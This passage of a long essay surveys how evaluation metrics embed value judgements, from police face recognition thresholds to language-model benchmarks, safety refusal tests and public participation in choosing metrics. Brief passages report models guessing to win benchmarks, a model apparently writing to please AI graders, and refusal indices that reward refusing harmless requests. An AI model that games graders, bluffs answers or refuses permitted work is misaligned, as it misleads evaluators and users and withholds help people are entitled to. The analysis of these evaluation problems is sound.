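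In these tests, a system counts as "equitable" if differences between groups are not statistically significant or make no practical difference to the people affected. At 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers triggered false alerts: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Given the mix of volunteers, all three would be non-white about one time in five if the software treated everyone alike. Three people are too few to show bias or to rule it out. The stronger evidence in the system's favour is that false alerts were very rare for everybody.

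### Fixed numbers or open wording

For live face recognition, British police guidance suggests that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 should trigger a false alert. This limit let the laboratory clearly conclude that the threshold of 50 didn't meet the guidance, because the false alert rate for at least one group was too high. The main advantages of a fixed number are that anyone with the test results can check the conclusion, and that it doesn't depend on how badly a particular force wants more alerts.

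The limit works because it applies to something that happens to people. A law that fixed the similarity threshold instead would achieve much less, because programs score similarity on different scales, and a threshold of 0.8 may produce few false alerts in one program and many in another. Even with the same program and threshold, a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts.

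Applying a familiar number to a new problem can also hide a serious disparity. In the police database test at 0.80, 90.1% of searches for Black women who were not in the database correctly returned nobody, compared with 99.9% for white women. The ratio is 0.90, so the system would pass a four-fifths test on correct results, even though its false match rate was about 100 times as high for Black women.

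Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for the AI Act because its high-risk uses are too varied. Their argument is convincing against one number for exam marking, border control and cancer detection, but less so against a separate number for each common use. For example, regulators could set a minimum recall for software that sends cancer patients home and revise it as the technology improves.

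Open wording lets a hospital or a police force take its own circumstances into account, but it protects people only if someone independent can challenge the result. British police considered equality when they set the database threshold, as their general duty required, and then chose a threshold that produced more leads. That may have been defensible, but the public could not judge it without knowing the threshold, the error rates or how many true matches were at stake. New York's experience shows that a fixed formula is also little use if employers don't publish the ratio and officials don't check.

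The AI Act's documentation duties would help with some of this, because providers have to record and justify their metrics. They would help more if providers also had to set the acceptance level before testing and report misses and false alarms separately for each group. In Britain, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a law on police face recognition and an independent body with power to enforce standards. To protect people equally across police forces, those standards would have to limit the rate of false matches in each group for a stated database size and image quality, with the threshold set to meet that limit.

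## Grading language models, 2022 to 2026

A face recognition program gives a similarity score, and testers who know whose face it is can check the result, but a language model gives prose. If someone asks it about a mole that has changed colour, it may give sound advice that the person can't follow, or clear advice that is wrong, and it may answer differently the next time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers needed ways to turn such answers into numbers. Truong and colleagues point out that judgements of the same output can contradict each other when the users or methods differ.

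Evaluators have mostly marked answers right or wrong, checked them against a list of criteria, asked people which of two answers they prefer, or averaged the results of many tests. With each method, someone has to decide what makes an answer good, whether that is the author of the answer key, the experts who write the criteria, the voters, or the people who weight the tests.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

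The simplest method is to ask questions with short, definite answers and count how many the model gets right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by saying "I don't know", so it maximises its expected score by always guessing. A model that guesses 1,000 strangers' birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will outscore a model that declines to answer.

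Models do behave like this. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1, answering earns more than zero on average when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > t.$$

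A model should then answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. With a penalty of 1, guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, above 90%. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The penalty is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out, and it is zero under ordinary marking.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions might still lead a grader to score a fair answer containing a false statement above "I don't know". The researchers argue that developers train models to do well on such tests, and that this is one reason models keep making things up. Their argument rests on the incentive these benchmarks do create, not on an experiment.

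Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They propose stating a threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question, even if its value is arbitrary. A model that can judge its own confidence could then adapt to any threshold, and the same model might perform best at all of them. This is a good way to test whether a model can follow a threshold, but a hospital that installs the model still has to choose one.

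### What AA-Omniscience rewards

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark with a penalty in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. If $c$ is the number of correct answers and $i$ the number of incorrect ones, the main score is

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{\text{all questions} - c}.$$

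The index scores partly correct answers as zero, the same as refusals. The second formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know.

These guessing rates vary widely. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

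A low guessing rate isn't enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on one of the Artificial Analysis leaderboards, at 1%. A model that never answered anything would have a guessing rate of zero and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues admit that this index would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their original test, but reply that no real model came close to never answering, since all of them attempted at least 42% of the questions.

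The index sets the penalty at 1, which means a threshold of 50%. The published figures for three models show how much depends on that choice. (The share of right answers for Opus 5.5 follows from its index and guessing rate, and the scores for a penalty of 9 are approximate.)

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Wrong | 17% | 5% | 2% |
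| Score with no penalty | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Each model comes first in one row. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Opus 5.5, and someone who would act on a false answer might prefer Argon. The last row may be unfair to Opus 5.5, because the test's instructions say only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. If they had stated the nine-point penalty, the model might have declined more questions.

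Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would mean that a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds one third. Artificial Analysis (2025) defends penalizing wrong answers on factual questions but not on every task, arguing that nobody should make up facts, while a failed attempt at writing a program can still be useful. This distinction is reasonable if the user can see that the program failed.

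A model could also answer and indicate how sure it is, but the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Hedging had an AUC of 0.56 for separating wrong answers from right ones, little better than chance.

Another approach is to score a model's stated probabilities. In a newer test, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives right answers between 50 and 100 points and wrong ones between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence. Such a score rewards honest probabilities only if it is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

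### Experts' points and model judges

Many useful answers have no single correct version. For these, experts can write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain, with points for each. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies this to medicine. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to create it, and that it contains 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score for a conversation is

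$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}.$$

Suppose a rubric for the question about the mole gives 9 points for telling the person to see a doctor soon, 5 for asking how long the mole has been changing and 4 for using plain language. One answer includes the advice to see a doctor but uses jargon and leaves out the question. Another includes the question and uses plain language but leaves out the advice. Both score 9 out of 18. A patient might think the second answer far worse, but a developer who trains a model to score well on this rubric will teach it to treat the two as equal.

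The physicians' points therefore become the standard for good advice. This is clearly better than marking exam questions in some ways, because the criteria fit realistic conversations and anyone who disagrees with a criterion can find it and propose a different value. But the physicians decide how to weigh a patient's safety against being understood, and patients may weigh these differently. Averaging then gives a conversation about a cold the same weight as one about a heart attack. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, the best models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

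Some rubrics give no credit for partly correct answers. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra passed 33% of the tasks. If every task had the average number of criteria and the model was equally likely to meet each one, independently of the others, this pass rate would correspond to meeting about 92% of the criteria. Whether 33% or 92% is the better description depends on how much an omission matters. A contract summary that leaves out one exclusion may be worthless, while a market report with one missing figure may be nearly as good as a complete one.

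The choice of whether to give partial credit can also change the ranking. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks, Artificial Analysis gave partial credit for each objective a model completed, and Grok 4.6 came second to GPT-6 Astra. When the firm counted only tasks in which a model completed every objective, Claude Fable 5.1 came second. Both methods score a task as zero if the model breaks a safety rule, so completing objectives in that task can't offset the violation.

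Experts can't read every answer, so evaluators usually use another language model to check which criteria an answer meets. Jackson and colleagues also use a model judge for AA-Omniscience. They chose the one that agreed best with human graders among those they tried. Kalai and colleagues warn that model judges sometimes mark wrong answers as correct.

Like errors in an answer key, a judge's mistakes matter most when they favour some models over others. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a quarter of the criteria that answers don't meet. A model that really meets 70% will score 77.5%, and all other models will gain in the same way, so the ranking will stay the same. But if another model meets only 60% and writes so persuasively that the judge accepts half of the rest, it will score 80% and rank first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar problem in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its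 Head Gets Dumb* (2026), complaining that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect from Goodhart's law.

### Letting users vote

An evaluator can show people two answers and ask which they prefer, instead of writing criteria. Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025, ranks models this way. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company from 凤凰网, explains that people vote without knowing which models wrote the answers.

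A ranking needs a way to turn votes between pairs into one score per model. The usual method, borrowed from chess, gives each model a rating $R$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \quad \text{so} \quad R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{w}{1-w},$$

where $w$ is A's share of the votes against B. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, it is 100 points ahead. If B also wins 64% against C, then A should be 200 points ahead of C and win about 76% of their contests. With many models, a computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes.

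The ratings depend on who votes. Suppose that programmers prefer model A in 70% of their votes, and everyone else prefers model B in 80% of theirs. If programmers cast 60% of the votes, A wins

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50,$$

and the models tie. If programmers cast 70% of the votes, A wins 55% and leads by about 35 points. If they cast half, A trails by 35 points. Nobody has changed their mind in any of these cases. A ranking of this kind counts the preferences of people who visit the site, in proportion to how often they vote. It leaves out people who are affected by a model's answers without asking for them, such as a patient whose doctor uses a chatbot.

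*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* argues that this difficulty grows with a model's popularity, because a model that affects more people affects more communities, and those communities are more likely to have conflicting ideas of a good answer. Separate rankings for different groups of users would show such conflicts, though somebody would have to choose the groups.

Sometimes no ranking fits the votes. If a third of voters prefer X to Y to Z, a third prefer Y to Z to X, and a third prefer Z to X to Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. The rating method gives all three models the same score, which hides the two-to-one majority in each pair.

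Voting lets people ask their own questions, so the test covers what they want from a chatbot, and developers can't memorise an answer key. But voters can only reward what they notice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A voter who doesn't know the facts may prefer a false answer to an honest "I'm not sure". Each vote also counts the same, whether the losing answer was slightly dull or seriously harmful.

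### Adding up different tests

Buyers and journalists often want one number for a model's overall ability, so evaluators combine several tests. A well-known example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as a weighted average of nine tests in which four areas count for 25% each: office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

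The weights can decide which model wins. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives these results for two leading models on three of the tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 46% | 42% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 68% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 59% | 63% |
| Average with equal weights | 57.7% | 56.3% |

Every difference is four points, so Opus 5.5 wins unless the science test has more than half the weight. A laboratory that wants help with research might well give the science test that much weight.

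Rescaling the scores can also reverse the ranking. Evaluators sometimes rescale each test so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0, which stops a test with a wide range of scores from dominating the average. If the worst scores in the group were 6% for coding, 18% for expert questions and 43% for research tasks, Opus 5.5 would have rescaled scores of 100, 100 and 80, an average of 93.3. GPT-6 Astra would have 90, 92 and 100, an average of 94, and would rank first. Adding a weak model that scores 13% on the research tasks would widen the range of that test. Opus 5.5's score on it would rise from 80 to 92, bringing its average to 97.3 and putting it back in first place.

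Economists who study voting have long known about such problems, and their results apply here if we treat tests as voters and models as candidates. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking can meet three modest-seeming conditions for every possible set of rankings. Applied to models, the conditions are that the overall ranking puts A above B if every test does, that the order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two, and that no single test always decides the result.

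Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem unless the scores are comparable, which here means knowing how many points on one test are worth a point on another. A weighted average of unscaled scores meets all three conditions only because somebody has decided, for example, how many points of coding ability are worth a point of medical knowledge, which mathematics can't determine.

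In September 2026, changes to the index altered a new model's standing within days. On 4 September Artificial Analysis introduced a new version, on which GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and came second to Claude Fable 5.1. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a French report of the same date, reported that independent evaluators, including Artificial Analysis, had found no major advance. By 9 September the firm had replaced two of the tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra outscored Fable 5.1 on both new tests.

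The next version of the index, in October, widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, from 3 points to 12. (The weights of that open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released.) This may be partly because harder tests spread the scores out more. Anyone using the index to judge how far open models lag would have needed to know which version they were looking at.

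The firm had good reasons for these changes. The best models had nearly reached the maximum on some of the old tests, and developers can train on public questions, so the firm raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 60%. It concedes that the index may not suit every use, but considers it a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". That may be true for someone who wants a rough idea of the state of the field, but a buyer with a particular task would learn more from the component scores. As Raschka points out, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for office work and 13.0 for science.

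Combining tests can also change what each one rewards. The index doesn't use AA-Omniscience's own formula. It gives 10% of the weight to the share of right answers, $c$, and 5% to one minus the guessing rate, $h$. Working out how one more guess changes both parts shows that guessing pays when a model's confidence exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2(1-c) + 1 - h}.$$

The threshold is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 84% for Claude Opus 5.5. AA-Omniscience on its own sets it at 50% for every model. As with F1, the weight of an error now depends on the model being tested, which probably nobody intended.

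### Refusing the harmful and answering the harmless

Developers want models to refuse to help with crimes such as fraud but to answer innocent questions that sound similar. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal may be trying to prevent an overdose. A model can fail by helping someone do harm or by refusing a harmless request.

In December 2026 Arena published a safety test that counts only the first kind of failure. It took 735 requests that it judged a model should refuse, including requests for help with scams and hacking, from 180,000 real conversations. It then gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models that could use software tools in an isolated environment. The formula is

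$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the model helped}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

Scores averaged about 15% and ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score a perfect 0%, much as a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been 98.2% accurate in 1884.

The test's strength is that it records what models do. In 29.5% of cases, according to 凤凰网, a model took some action before finally refusing. A test of only the final answer would have counted those cases as refusals. Arena calls the ranking a preview because it ran the test offline, without real people asking follow-up questions, and has so far covered only open-weight models.

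The compliance rate depends on whether one counts runs or requests. M3.1 Flash helped in 44.2% of runs, but it helped at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of requests. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently. The rate per run describes a person who asks once and gives up, while the rate per request is the relevant one for a criminal who keeps trying.

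Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers both kinds of failure, combining five tests to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm presents it as a way to help people choose a model. Any such index has to weigh the two failures against each other. The simplest way would be to average the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered:

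$$\text{balance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{harmful refused} + \text{harmless answered}).$$

This is Peirce's tornado measure on a different scale, with the same hidden weights. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. Model P refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so its balance is 94%. Model Q refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, so its balance is 94.5%. Compared with Q, P helps with 8 fewer harmful requests and refuses 8,991 more harmless ones. Q is better unless helping with one harmful request is as bad as about 1,100 needless refusals.

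Few people would set the ratio that high for a request to write an insulting poem, but most would set it far higher for a request to help make a biological weapon. A single ratio for all harmful requests can't reflect both views, so it would make more sense to score different kinds of harm separately and set a limit for the worst kinds. Evaluators also have to decide which requests count as harmful, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the score even if they accept the weights.

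### Political even-handedness

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That autumn two laboratories published their own ways of measuring political bias, each using a language model as the judge.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or presenting only one side. OpenAI defends this approach by arguing that people ask chatbots open-ended questions, whereas many earlier tests had models fill in multiple-choice political quizzes.

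OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The total includes answers to requests for recipes and code. If one answer in 1,000 concerned a contested political question, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. The estimate is relevant to how often users encounter bias, but readers can learn little from it about how the model handles politics.

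Anthropic used pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. The main score was

$$\text{even-handedness} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the model helped both sides equally well}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A model that refuses both requests also treats them equally, so Anthropic reported refusals separately. Sonnet 4.5 graded all the models, including itself, which is an obvious weakness, and Anthropic repeated the grading with other models to check the results.

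Both methods depend on a judgement about which questions have two sides. Pairing essays for and against a higher minimum wage seems fair to most people, but pairing essays that argue vaccines do and do not cause autism does not, because the evidence is overwhelmingly against a link. A model that argued both sides of the vaccine question equally well would raise its score for even-handedness while spreading a falsehood. In Truong and colleagues' terms, the dispute is about whether a difference in the strength of the evidence justifies unequal treatment. The political labels raise a similar problem, since a position that counts as moderate in the United States may be well to the right or left of centre elsewhere.

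Anthropic acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition, and published its test so that others could use or change it. A critic can remove the prompt pairs that seem wrong, add others and recalculate the score. The people whose views the test is meant to treat fairly did not help choose the original pairs.

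## Attempts to let affected people choose the metric, 2018 to 2026

The people affected by a model's mistakes rarely choose the metric used to score it. Since 2018, some researchers have tried to involve them, either by inferring how they weigh different errors from their choices or by asking them to set the criteria. Others ask developers only to publish the metric they chose and their reasons, so that outsiders can object.

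### Recovering a cost ratio from choices

Few people can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, but they may be able to say which of two sets of results they prefer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) uses such comparisons in a method called metric elicitation. By the threshold rule, someone with a cost ratio of $k$ should prefer a threshold of $1/(1+k)$, so finding the threshold whose results they like best reveals the ratio.

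Suppose a model gives 1,280 patients correct probabilities of cancer, spread evenly from 0% to 100%. (Half of them have cancer, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.) At a threshold of $t$ it misses $640t^2$ cancers and raises $640(1-t)^2$ false alarms. The first round uses five thresholds:

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 640 |
| 25% | 40 | 360 |
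| 50% | 160 | 160 |
| 75% | 360 | 40 |
| 100% | 640 | 0 |

A doctor answers four questions, each comparing one row with the next. Suppose the doctor likes the 25% row best. Preferring it to the 0% row means the doctor considers 40 missed cancers less bad than 280 false alarms, so $k$ is below 7. Preferring it to the 50% row means the doctor considers 120 missed cancers worse than 200 false alarms, so $k$ is above 1.7. The best threshold must lie between 0% and 50%, and the method discards the rest.

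The second round divides that range into quarters. The doctor now prefers the results at 12.5%, with 10 missed cancers and 490 false alarms, to those at 25%. So 30 missed cancers are worse than 130 false alarms, and $k$ is above 4.3. Three more rounds narrow the range to between 12.5% and 15.6%. The midpoint is about 14.1%, which gives

$$k = \frac{1 - 0.141}{0.141} \approx 6.1.$$

A doctor whose real ratio was 6 would have given these answers. The search took 20 questions, and four more would halve the remaining range again. Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person with known weights for the two kinds of error, and it recovered the weights almost exactly.

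### Do people have stable weights?

Real people may not behave like the simulated one. The basic method assumes that they care only about the counts of right and wrong predictions, and that each error is as bad as the last. At a clinic with room for 400 biopsies, the 401st false alarm might be much worse than the first. The method also assumes that people answer wrongly only when the two options are almost equally good to them. If the doctor mistakenly chose the 50% row over the 25% row in the first round, the search would keep the range from 25% to 75% and could never return a ratio above 3.

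Some evidence on how consistently people answer comes from studies of a different choice, in which participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put such pairs to 30 people in one study and 82 in another, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided the group, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6–20% among 404 people, with more changes when the pair involved more trade-offs.

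People may change their answers about kidney allocation because a week of thought has given them better reasons, or because they are tired. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, and that others seemed to vary at random. A developer can't tell from the choices alone why an answer changed, so they have to decide whether to use the first answer, the last one or an average.

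The assumption that people add up weighted factors is also doubtful. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of choice in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Ten used cut-offs or other non-linear rules. Someone using a cut-off might, for example, ignore a patient's drinking until it passed a certain level. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their judgements.

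*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reported the first trial of metric elicitation with real people. Ten people in their twenties compared results for a cancer test, and their answers implied cost ratios from 1.8 to 31, with six of the ten between 6 and 7. Each person then answered 15 random comparisons. The recovered ratio predicted at least 87% of the answers for nine people and 73% for the tenth. However, the study had no baseline, and many random pairs may be so lopsided that any sensible ratio would predict the answer.

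In interviews afterwards, all participants thought that missing cancers was worse than raising false alarms, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Ali and colleagues take this as support for their method, since people could compare results without being able to name a ratio. We would also expect these answers if some participants had no definite ratio for the method to find. Participants said that a description of each error's financial or emotional consequences would have helped, so a different briefing might well have produced different ratios.

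### Food donations in Pittsburgh

The most thorough experiment in public participation involved 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping people connected with the charity design an algorithm to recommend recipients. The participants chose how the algorithm should weigh need against distance, so they were setting its objective and not just a score for judging it afterwards.

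Of the 23 initial participants, 15 completed every session. They included staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each person chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors, and a program fitted weights to the answers. Those who continued also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then picked the one they thought represented them better. Ten picked the fitted weights and five picked their own rule.

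People's answers depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member's choices between pairs emphasised travel time, while her handwritten rule emphasised income and poverty. She eventually kept the weights fitted to her choices, because she thought they reflected what mattered in practice. A recipient representative kept his handwritten rule because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and his fitted weights predicted 90%.

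For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings using a points system. With $m$ recipients, first place earned $m-1$ points, second place $m-2$, and so on. Participants also proposed how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave staff 46%, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because only three staff members took part, each had about five times as much influence as a recipient organisation.

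Participants agreed on which factors mattered but not on how much each should count. All of them favoured poorer areas and took distance into account. Staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Participants' algorithm |
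|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so donations could be spread more evenly without drawing on anyone's values. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' weights made a difference. The simulation took account of opening hours and types of food, but staff also had to find an organisation that would answer the phone and accept the donation.

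The charity's software eventually changed, but not in the way the participants had designed. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a tool, developed with Lee and another researcher, that removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food. It then ranks organisations higher if they are nearby or haven't received food for a while. These criteria are close to the two factors that staff had weighted most heavily. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the data have gaps in some of the areas the platform serves, and the description mentions no voting models. The original study gave people who eat the donated food no direct say, relying on staff at recipient organisations to speak for them.

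### Fairness metrics and community rubrics

Other researchers have let the public choose among existing fairness metrics. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) explained eight metrics to 18 people without AI knowledge, using a model that rates borrowers. Participants chose their favourites individually, then negotiated in teams. No metric was everyone's favourite, and the teams typically agreed on a combination of metrics.

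In a second study, *I think this is fair* (2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues let 26 people make more of the decisions that experts usually make. Participants decided which characteristics to protect, which metric to use for each one and how large a gap to allow. They wanted to protect many characteristics that the law doesn't cover, chose different metrics for different characteristics, and generally set stricter limits than experts do. Some preferred to design their own metric.

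Strict limits on many characteristics are hard to meet. The theorems about COMPAS rule out some combinations, and chance causes further failures. Suppose that a characteristic divides 1,000 borrowers into groups of 100 and 900, and that a model gives everyone a 70% chance of a good rating. The two groups' rates of good ratings would still differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. Participants' wishes still matter, but someone has to explain this problem to them before they settle on a limit. Both studies used prototypes, so no lender's system changed.

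*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports on work that asked people to define good results for image generators from scratch. Blind participants consistently wanted pictures of braille notetakers, a kind of portable device, to show a braille keyboard. Many real notetakers have an ordinary keyboard, so a check for realism would accept either. The participants' criterion is openly a value judgement by people whom the pictures represent, who chose the braille keyboard because it emphasises tactile culture and fits their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology.

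Letting a community choose its metric still requires someone to decide who speaks for the community. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a designated community lead works with members to define how they want images to represent them, and members then help design a metric for that representation. A different lead or different members could produce a different metric. The images will improve only if a developer uses the metric to train or select models.

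### Publishing the choice instead

Disclosure requires much less public participation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card would describe the model's intended uses, the metrics and the reasons for choosing them, the decision threshold, and results for different groups of people. The AI Act requires similar documentation for high-risk systems.

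In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but the sections on evaluation and limitations, which would matter most to affected people choosing a metric, were among those most often left empty. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models rose moderately. This suggests that people notice when a card exists, but downloads can't show whether anyone read the metrics or chose differently because of them.

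Readers may also struggle to understand the reported results. Before the cancer task, Ali and colleagues checked whether their participants understood tables of right and wrong predictions. All ten had degrees, yet they were uncomfortable with some of the questions. If a card gives results only at the threshold the developer chose, readers can't compare that choice with the alternatives. With results at several thresholds, a hospital could apply its own cost ratio.

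### Should anyone write the weights down?

Metric elicitation and model cards are both based on the idea that stating value judgements explicitly helps. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued for this in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who turns down an applicant can hide the reason or may not know it, whereas the designer of an algorithm has to specify its objective. A court or regulator can then examine the trade-offs, provided the law requires organisations to keep records and allow access to them.

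The Pittsburgh study supports this on a small scale. Staff compared their models and found that some favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but began to doubt it after seeing the volunteers' weights. Seeing the staff's weights also allowed a volunteer to object to how little weight staff gave to poverty and access to food, and she trusted the charity less as a result.

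A common philosophical objection is that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A doctor might be unable to choose between model C, which misses 3 melanomas and raises 100 false alarms, and model D, which misses 8 and raises 18. If the doctor thought the two were equal, removing one false alarm from D should make D better. If the doctor still can't choose, there may be no number of false alarms that the doctor considers as bad as one missed melanoma. Sileno and Zurek's account of values allows for this, since it doesn't require a numerical scale and may leave some options unranked.

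Metric elicitation can't record such an answer. Ali and colleagues' interface had a button under each option labelled "I prefer this one", and the search uses every click as evidence of a ratio. It also gives misleading results for people who refuse to trade missed cancers for false alarms at all. Someone who always chose the results with the fewest missed cancers would end up, after five rounds, with a threshold of about 1.6%, which implies that they consider one missed cancer as bad as 63 false alarms.

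Defenders of explicit weights can reply that the hospital has to install something, and if it picks C over B and D, it acts as if a missed melanoma were as bad as between about 16 and 400 false alarms. This is a good reason to calculate and publish the range, but it doesn't show that anybody holds a particular ratio within it. The hospital may have chosen C simply because it has enough dermatologists for 100 extra appointments.

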